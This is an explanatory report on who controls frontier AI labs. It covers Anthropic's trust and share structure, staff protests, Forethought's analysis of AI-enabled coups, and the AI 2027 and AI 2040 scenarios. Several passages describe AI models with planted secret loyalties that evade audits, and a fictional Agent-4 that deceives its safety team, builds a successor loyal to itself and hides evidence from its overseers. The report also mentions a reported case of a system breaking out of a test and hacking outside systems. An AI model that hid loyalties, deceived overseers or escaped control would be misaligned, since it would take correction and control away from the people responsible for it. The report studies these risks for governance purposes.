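Anthropic gives partial control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are meant to help it balance profit against its public purpose. A special class of shares gives the Trust the power to elect directors. Under the original design, it would elect one of five directors at first and three later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of the seven directors.

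When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it added a counterweight by giving a company owned by seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share pays nothing, and the founders keep their voting majority however much of their own stock they sell. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the seven decide by majority how to use the share, so any four can outvote all the public investors. Anthropic created five classes of shares but offered only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

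The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust acts through the board, where it can elect and remove four directors. Those four could dismiss him by four votes to three, but only if all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed. One of the seats was vacant in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force before the listing allowed the chief executive to break a tie on the board. Under that charter, a three-to-three vote would formally have left the decision to Amodei.

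Anthropic's founders may also be able to overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that they can do so if the employees side with them, and that the Trust would effectively run the company once enough founders had left. Employees hold a separate class of shares that vote only on limited matters. Outsiders know little about the Trust's internal rules beyond the company's own descriptions, because its governing agreement is not public.

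Corporate lawyers worry instead that such bodies are not accountable enough. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's old board with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose members could not easily be removed by the brand's owner, Unilever. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after a political dispute over the brand in 2021. The law professor Jesse Fried complained that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted". The criticism is fair when an oversight body has legal protection and little to lose. But a body whose members the owners can dismiss at will cannot restrain those owners, and even strong legal protection may not be enough. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within a week.

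Anthropic's Trust would face some of the same pressures if it moved against Amodei. Anthropic's seven founders include several of its senior leaders, and they could leave together, as they left OpenAI in 2020. The company also depends heavily on suppliers. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google, its main cloud suppliers, each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. The shares Anthropic reserves mainly for strategic partners carry no ordinary votes, but a supplier can still exert pressure through its contracts. Anthropic would be less vulnerable financially than OpenAI was in 2023, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

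### Staff as a check

OpenAI's employees prevailed in 2023 because nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave, and another employer was ready to take them. Their threat brought back the chief executive whom the board had tried to remove, and it led to changes to the board itself. It therefore checked the board's power but not the chief executive's.

Later protests have sought to change what the labs do. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating the kind of arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

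A broader statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Its signatories warned that automated research could speed up AI development until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed as well as ordinary employees. The signatories included Pachocki and Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI. Willison (2026) records a total of 1,324 signatories.

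The signatories of the 2026 letter were a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an early count of 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind division. They made up 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees, based on approximate staff numbers from LinkedIn. In 2023, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed that year's letter. The 2026 signatories also addressed their request to Washington and did not threaten their employers, because they believed that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

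The statement made it easier for lab leaders to discuss a slowdown. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Pachocki later proposed common limits for the labs. But the statement did not lead any lab to announce that it would slow down on its own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents, filed three months later, as indicating that the company will pace its work only if the rest of the industry does too. Critics on the left doubt that the proposal would restrain the companies even if it succeeded. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argues that it could make the labs indispensable to writing the rules meant for them. That risk is real, because the labs have most of the relevant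 expertise, but it depends on who designs the system and who inspects the results.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He left two months before any of his equity would have vested (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so he could not profit from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

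Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). No public evidence shows that the resignation prompted the essay or changed any model's schedule, although the timing suggests a connection. Amodei was also under pressure from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who had urged the labs on 4 September to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

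In an opinion piece on the resignation, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on employees to learn about problems inside an AI company. Employees see these problems early, but they can lose a career and a fortune by speaking out, and their leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of their work. Anthropic's listing has changed the financial side of that choice. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most of the remaining shares stay locked up for up to 180 days. Until the lock-up ends, an employee whose warning lowers the share price also lowers the value of stock they cannot yet sell.

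## The Forethought report on coups made possible by AI

OpenAI's employees could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if leaders no longer needed employees, officials or soldiers. It argues that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, and that the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are best placed to attempt this. It makes no claim about how many of them would want to.

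The report's argument is about AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and could run robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.

### Why rulers depend on other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. According to Davidson and colleagues, mature democracies rarely face military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

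That expectation matters as much as the loyalty itself. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that military plotters succeed by convincing the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. Nobody wants to fight on the losing side, so each unit does what it expects the others to do. A tenth of an army can therefore win if the rest stand aside. In a stable democracy, these expectations protect the government, because any soldier who joins a plot expects the others to arrest him.

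A plotter would not need to persuade an automated army. Davidson thinks 10% of such a force might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI could also weaken resistance after a coup. A general strike has little effect if machines can do the strikers' work, and a ruler with enough loyal machines could discard even the allies who helped him to power.

The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a coup. Owners of capital and political leaders have historically depended on the population for production and military strength. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have less reason to maintain public education or support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Davidson and colleagues compare it to the "resource curse", in which governments funded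 by oil are less accountable to their citizens than those funded by taxes. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could become less accountable in the same way.

The report also estimates how much labour a single AI company might command by 2030. It assumes that the largest company has computing power equal to 100 million H100 chips, about 57 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform roughly 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as the brain:

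10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

The number of AI workers varies by a factor of 10,000, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. But even at the lowest estimate, a company's leaders would have a million expert workers that never sleep or resign.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup more likely. One is singular loyalty, meaning an AI workforce that obeys one person ahead of the law or the institution it works for. This loyalty could be open. Military AI systems already follow instructions and leave legal questions to their human operators, so a president could present an obedient robot army as a continuation of normal practice. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would violate the intention of the American Constitution, but he was not confident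 that the text forbids it. In a war or another emergency, officials might deploy these systems before anyone had settled the legal question.

AI could also have a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines this as someone deliberately causing a model to advance a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. A misaligned model also has goals its developers did not want, but nobody gave it those goals on purpose. Secret loyalties are especially dangerous when AI builds AI, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, including those that governments and armies later buy. In 2025, instilling such a loyalty would have involved so many engineers that somebody would probably have noticed.

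Exclusive access means a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else. They could use it to plan political campaigns, find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards or develop weapons. If everyone had equally capable systems, rival groups could keep each other in check. Exclusive access also makes the two kinds of loyalty easier to achieve, because a leader could ask the AI how to win approval for obedient systems, or use it to hide a loyalty from less capable auditors.

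### Concentration between labs and within one

The report predicts that fewer organisations will develop frontier AI, because training costs are rising, the first lab to automate research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge several labs into one project for security reasons. So far, the field has become more crowded. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the difficult test of scientific knowledge that the report uses as a guide. By July 2026, six labs had models close to the frontier. The prediction could still come true, because it mainly concerns what happens once AI does most of the research.

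Power can become more concentrated within a lab even if the number of labs stays the same. When the report appeared, many employees could use their company's newest models with few restrictions, and the public received a more limited version some months later. The authors expect companies to restrict dangerous models more tightly, even for staff, and chief executives or senior officials to demand exemptions for themselves. As AI takes over research, fewer employees will need access to the best system.

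Recent evidence fits this part of the report better. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, but an executive's misuse of the systems would be just as hard to spot. People still set the broad direction of research and decide which models to release.

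### Three routes to power

A company leader, a head of state and a military official would start with different advantages.

| Who | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Controls the strongest AI and the systems that develop it | Has no legal authority over the state or its forces | Staff, auditors, rival labs, government buyers |
| Head of state | Has legal authority over the armed forces and much of the government | Usually depends on companies for AI | Courts, legislators, officials, AI suppliers |
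| Military official | Commands forces and may have access to restricted systems | Has no lawful claim to govern | Other commanders, soldiers, the civilian government |

A head of state could seize power openly. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on the office, as happened when Venezuela went from a long-standing democracy to authoritarian rule. Such a leader could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI and give a lawful-sounding reason for each step. Davidson told AXRP that military AI openly loyal to the president might be enough for a coup on its own, even if the president's opponents had equally good AI for planning and analysis.

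A company leader would already have the best AI but would need to hide its loyalty to them, possibly for years. Five years later, someone might test an old model with a better method and expose the plot. Modern forces would also use many specialised systems, so a loyalty hidden in one general model might never reach the weapons. Davidson saw these obstacles as grounds for hope. He could not think of an arms manufacturer that had seized power with its own weapons. He said this was because weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and because the state buys from several manufacturers. Neither reason would apply if one AI company's systems designed and operated most of a country's weapons.

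Military officials have the most direct access to force, but today they need thousands of people to cooperate with them. Automation could reduce that number, and so could dependence on a single AI adviser, since whoever controlled the adviser could influence every commander at once. Dividing command among many officers would reduce both dangers.

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he called the number "very made up". To explain it, he imagined two necessary steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both, and wondered whether several possible routes should push the figure higher. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the risk, but there is no record of past cases to test it against.

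### The story of a chief executive

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by Kastner (2025), describes a takeover from within an AI company. Its timetable comes from AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the same group. In the summer of 2027, the head of a fictional lab called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. AI already does most of the lab's research, so he uses it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. A few compliant employees help without knowing the purpose.

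The government then creates an oversight committee, but the AI it supervises already serves OpenBrain's chief executive. Officials merge the rival labs into OpenBrain's project. The rivals' leaders demand an audit, which finds nothing. The AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces while quietly improving the chief executive's reputation. After an ally wins the 2028 presidential election, the chief executive governs from behind the scenes without needing to use force.

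This would work only if developers could give AI the goals they intend and others could not reliably check those goals. One lab would also need a commanding lead and a head willing to seize power. The AI Futures Project's team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not take over. The commanding lead is the assumption least like conditions in 2026. The fictional OpenBrain stays three to six months ahead of its American rivals during a takeoff, when a few months represent years of ordinary progress. No real lab has shown a lead of that size.

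### Evidence of hidden loyalties

The closest real case to a hidden loyalty is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. The case shows that a widely used model can favour its owner's views without users being told, though it does not show that anyone gave Grok a hidden loyalty.

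Researchers have since trained hidden loyalties into models to test whether auditors can find them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in limited circumstances and otherwise behave normally. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, though they did somewhat better once they knew which politician the models favoured. An automated check of the training data did find the planted examples, but it became less precise as they were mixed with more ordinary data.

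Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic about outside tests, which it says could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The two findings may concern different kinds of loyalty. Auditors would have few chances to see a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, but it would also be of limited use to someone planning a coup. A model that looked for ways to help its master in every situation would be far more useful, but would probably reveal its loyalty more often.

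Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that models cannot yet sustain this broader kind of loyalty because they lack the necessary awareness of their situation and ability to pursue hidden plans independently. They expect this could change soon. They also consider all the main defences underdeveloped: securing training systems, checking data, examining finished models and monitoring them in use.

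Checking data may become less effective than it was in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that training data can pass on a trait even if no single item looks suspicious, and that someone with access to the training process could also tamper with the monitor. A company's own leaders might have that access. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper the agenda summarises, still considers the problem manageable, partly because investigators can test whether a model favours particular people or organisations.

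### Would force be enough?

A coup leader also has to govern, which is hard without some acceptance from the public. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. He says Ghana's soldiers needed the rest of society to keep the country running, whereas AI might do that work for a future coup leader. The AI would have to be able to run farms, hospitals and power stations as well as research labs. Until such AI exists, the public would keep much of its leverage. Davidson also expects a president with a robot army to avoid unnecessary force to appear legitimate.

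A different weakness of quiet manipulation is that the people who lose power have every reason to investigate why. In a LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter doubted that anyone could greatly shift the balance of power without the losers noticing foul play. The author answered that he had imagined an AI with superhuman political skill. This assumption makes the story consistent but gives no independent reason to think such an AI could fool everyone.

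### Rivals with their own AI

If several groups have powerful AI, they can use it against anyone who attempts a coup. Davidson told AXRP that two independent labs could provide much of this protection. Each could audit the other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one lab's system shut down a robot run by the other's.

The close competition between labs in 2026 therefore protects against a rogue chief executive, provided that their unreleased models are also close in ability. It protects less against a president, because whoever chooses the software for the army's robots and the ministries decides whom those systems obey. Opponents could use their own AI to analyse the president's plans, but they could not install it in the robots or give it a ministry's legal powers.

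### A coup that hands power to AI

A leader who can secretly make a model loyal to himself also has reason to fear that the model is hiding goals of its own. The model might help him take power and then ignore him. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested that this risk could deter a company leader, who already has a comfortable life and a lot to lose.

Davidson was not convinced, because a company could keep some of its tests secret from the model and might have good evidence that the model was loyal. A leader who had already accepted some risk of misalignment by releasing the model might also think a coup added little to that risk. But Davidson conceded that a plotter would probably need to deploy the AI in the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, so concern about misalignment could hold the plotter back.

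Evidence from 2026 makes such confidence harder to justify. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This makes it harder for auditors to stop a would-be dictator. It should also worry the dictator, who could not be sure whom the AI really served. But that risk deters only leaders who take misalignment seriously, and an overconfident leader could seize power and then lose it to the AI.

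### Who should have access?

Giving everyone the strongest AI would reduce the advantage of a small group, but it would also give terrorists and hostile states dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different rules for different uses. They would share planning and strategy tools widely. Several government bodies would oversee military research. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect important systems. Employees and outside auditors would have access to the AI that conducts AI research.

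Companies have partly followed the advice on hacking. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in important software, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Cyber in a similar way. This kept the tools from many potential attackers while letting more than one organisation use them. But the companies chose the recipients, so they kept a good deal of the power that the report wants others to be able to check.

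### Which safeguards exist?

The report recommends that companies publish rules for their models, including rules against helping with coups or creating hidden loyalties. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is the clearest example. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", as Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic also tells Claude not to pursue hidden agendas or favour the company's interests when helping users.

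These rules have large gaps. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not all its specialised ones, and the company has said that military models would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri objects that a private company wrote the rules without democratic approval. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that the document does not specify who may change it or who must approve a change. According to a Lawfare commentary, power lies with the company that builds and configures the model. A rule that Claude must disobey Anthropic would offer little protection if Anthropic's leaders could secretly train a version without it.

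Telling AI to follow the law also leaves difficult questions open, because laws can be unclear, and courts, legislators and a president may disagree about what they require. Filan pointed out that the United States itself began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that it might be unwise to make every future government impossible to resist. But an automated army would have to follow some rule when the authorities disagreed, and choosing that rule in advance would effectively decide who wins a constitutional crisis.

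Audits for hidden loyalties are less developed than published rules. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine models, training data and training code. In 2026, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* was still urging developers to test for loyalty to particular people or organisations in their safety audits. Some outside scrutiny exists, such as METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data, but Pistillo and colleagues found that companies disclose how much work they have handed to AI only voluntarily, irregularly and using their own measures.

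A powerful leader could try to remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that contract terms and government oversight are harder to remove than a company's internal policies, because somebody else has to agree. They also think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts.

Using several suppliers would limit the damage if one company's AI had a hidden loyalty. The suppliers would need to use independently developed models, since ten contractors relying on the same model could all inherit the same flaw. The research agenda still lists this as something governments should do. By 2026, the American military had become dependent on one model. According to Abiri, its forces kept using Claude that year after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

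A single national AI project would make such dependence much worse. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid one unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, such as theft by foreign states or a reckless race between companies. If a government does create one, they want legislators and courts to oversee it, several organisations to sell access to its models, and no official to be able to direct it alone. Davidson would prefer several regulated labs, but he told AXRP that a carefully designed national project could be safer than the present arrangement, which places few limits on company leaders or on what a president can demand from them.

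## Scenarios of a committee, a national project and a negotiated slowdown

Forecasters have worked through several scenarios in which someone other than the head of the leading company directs AI development during a takeoff. Control could belong to a joint committee of officials and executives, a single national project, or many companies working under an agreement between the United States and China. None of these arrangements exists, but the detailed scenarios show which decisions someone would have to make and how little time there might be to make them.

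### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American lab that Kastner later used in his story about a scheming chief executive. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it in April 2025 as a forecast, writing at each step what they thought most likely to happen next. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project.

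In *AI 2027*, the government gains control gradually and late. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its newest model to the White House, since the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company. *AI 2027* predicts that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or too deferential. Somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. China then steals the model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By September, a system called Agent-4 has sped up research about 50 times, and the safety team finds signs that it is deceiving them. In October, a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

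The government expands its contract with OpenBrain only at this point, creating an Oversight Committee through which several officials help run the company alongside its leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest, much as OpenAI's directors gave way to staff in 2023.

In *AI 2027*, the committee must decide whether to keep using the AI system Agent-4. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and at a progress multiplier of 50, each month's pause gives up about four years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, and the multiplier covers only that half. The scenario has two endings, and only two committee members vote differently between them.

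In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. The committee retains its formal authority and keeps approving what the AI proposes. December 2027, two months after the vote, is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The 2028 election plays no part in this ending. In 2030, the AI kills almost everyone.

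In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers help catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain replaces it with a slower system whose reasoning people can read. To protect the company's lead, the president shuts down the projects of its five nearest American competitors under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, and its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the new structure. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

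The committee's members do not trust each other, so they adopt rules. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. The committee's orders override those of any single leader. All members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to plot with the AI's help. These are real checks, but only the 10 to 20 people on the committee can use them.

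### The committee and the 2028 election

In the slowdown ending, the vice president runs for president and is far behind in March 2028. By then OpenBrain's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee argues about who may use it and settles on equal access for both major parties, partly out of principle and partly because a member who objected could go to the press. Over the summer, the administration releases more information and signs a treaty with China. The vice president has a five-point lead by September and wins easily.

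AI 2027 describes this election as mostly fair, but one detail in the scenario makes that doubtful. In May, the government releases a superhuman model to the public with secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. The vice president belongs to the administration that built the model, so he would benefit more than his opponent, even if both had equal access to campaign advice.

The vice president's opponent wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress is too slow, and most voters accept this. But Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the public to realise eventually how much power the committee holds and to demand it back. The members would then have to surrender it or use the AI to end democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee, whose AI would already be running much of the government, industry and the armed forces. Congress would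 have real influence if the members were split, because neither side could then rely on the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would foresee this and fight over it among themselves in 2028, so voters might choose a president without knowing that a more important contest was under way.

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the AI for information about the AI. Six of its ten members can stop a dangerous system only if they know it is dangerous, and in the scenario they learn this from a few worried researchers and a leak.

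The timetable in *AI 2027* may be too early. The scenario presented it as roughly a median guess, but Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 by the time it was published. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that his median had since moved to 2030 and then back to about 2028.

### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted a more complete government takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, because he thought no start-up could keep such a system safe from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. The labs might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so he did not think it would have to buy them.

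He argued mainly that if China could steal the leading model, America would have no lead, and without a lead nobody could risk stopping to fix a safety problem. In April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined what such a project would require, covering the security of its buildings, chips, software and staff, as well as its ownership, funding and chain of command.

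In a 2024 analysis, Rose Hadshar of Forethought compared one Western project with several and leaned against merging the labs because a merger would concentrate power. Merging would end the race between the labs, but it could alarm China and make the race between countries worse. A single project could afford better security and would have fewer sites to protect, but it would also be the obvious target for foreign spies. Hadshar found the overall effects on racing and security uncertain. She found it much clearer that one project would leave fewer independent groups able to resist whoever ran it.

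*AI 2027* illustrates her doubts, though a story cannot confirm them. OpenBrain's security improves greatly in the months before the merger, so the government does not need the merger to get better protection. The merger does end competition among American labs, but China, now facing a rival with five times its compute, considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

The merger in that story is an example of soft nationalisation, in which a government controls what companies do without taking them over outright. It can use contracts, security clearances, seats on a committee or compulsory orders, and it might also take a shareholding. Its control can range from a contract that requires background checks but leaves the chief executive in charge to an order to sell most of a company's chips, which takes that authority away. A government could move from one to the other in small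 steps, each with a sensible reason, without ever holding a vote on whether to nationalise the industry.

Merging the labs would remove many independent checks. A merger of the five American frontier labs at the end of 2025 would have put about 38% of the world's AI compute under one command. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several companies in one country are already "a monopoly waiting to happen", because a government could nationalise them all and leave one man in control. He also asked how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if the judges did not know what the AI was doing or how it was trained.

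A single project makes most sense if theft is the greatest danger and the government has strong checks on its power. Strict security rules for several labs would provide much of the same protection against theft and leave more people able to refuse an improper order. But they would not stop the labs from racing each other, which is the best remaining argument for a merger.

### The campaign imagined in *AI 2040*

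In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a different answer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government makes good choices and that other countries behave realistically. Companies in the story build superintelligence in 2040, rather than in 2030 as they would have without action.

Little of importance happens before the 2028 election. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but the race continues. AI then becomes the main issue of the presidential campaign, and the candidates argue over five options. Kokotajlo described these options to Lawfare.

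| Plan | What the United States would do | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Race at full speed | No |
| C | Slow down by a few months at most, so as to stay ahead of China | No |
| B | Slow down a little and hold China back, through anything from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes | No |
| A | Scale up slowly and openly, with each side inspecting the other | Yes |
| S | Shut development down | Yes |

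Plans B and C depend on America's lead, which Kokotajlo put at about six months. A country that wants to stay ahead cannot spend more time on safety than its lead allows. The story does not reveal who wins the election, but the winner carries out the policy they campaigned for, which is Plan A in the main version.

### How the deal would work

The two governments would begin with chips. The few companies that design or manufacture advanced chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one or the other. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote parts of the new scenario, inspectors could make sure new chips went only to licensed data centres. Customer records and the size of existing data centres would help them find about 98.5% of the chips already in use.

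Inspectors from both countries would then watch what those chips did. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. The companies would do their research and training elsewhere and would have to publish all of it. Each government would regulate its own companies, but everyone could check the results.

The technology to verify a negotiated slowdown is not ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it needs one or two years of work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, reaches the broadly similar conclusion that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1%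 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

The United States and China would also set a ceiling on how capable AI could become and raise it together. Other countries would get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the income, but no real vote. AI would match top human experts by the mid-2030s, and development would pause at that level while vast numbers of these systems worked on alignment. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

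Publishing the research would also spread power. Companies that were behind could copy the leaders' methods, so several firms in several countries would reach the frontier. In the scenario, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. Anyone could look for hidden loyalties in a model, since its whole training process would be public. It would also be easier to see whether a regulator was punishing a company it disliked.

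Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37, and governments would limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the plan goes ahead.

The deal is not expected to last for ever. Governments might quarrel, as they did over earlier arms treaties, and the hidden 1.5% of chips could eventually produce dangerous AI. Better chips and algorithms would also make it possible to train powerful AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to become decisive, which is one reason the plan aims for 2040.

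### Would politicians agree to it?

Plan A's authors think it will probably not happen. Kokotajlo put its chance at 18% in August 2026, up from 15% a month earlier, and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement by lab employees had encouraged him. Lawfare's host linked the revision to an incident that July, in which an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked into outside systems. Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it, while Timewell's *ai 2040 forecast explained* (2026) gives 3% to 15%. All these estimates are rough judgements.

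In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that an alarmed president could not simply put Plan A into effect. Private companies own the labs and data centres, Congress controls the budget, courts would hear property claims, states influence construction and energy, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Even a president elected on Plan A could spend the first year in court.

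The likely candidates of 2026 also did not sound like those in the story. When Axios asked possible Democratic contenders about left-wing senator Bernie Sanders' campaign to pause AI for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), about half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed any support for a pause in building data centres, which is a much simpler idea than mutual inspection with China. But the election was more than two years away, and positions could change quickly after a serious accident.

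A reader who commented on the announcement of Plan A saw a different gap. If AI companies are unpopular and candidates compete to sound tough, one of them will promise to take the companies over. That promise is easier to explain than Plan A, and the law already offers ways to attempt a takeover. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The omission seems serious, because a campaign about the dangers of AI could easily lead to the national project that Plan A is meant to prevent.

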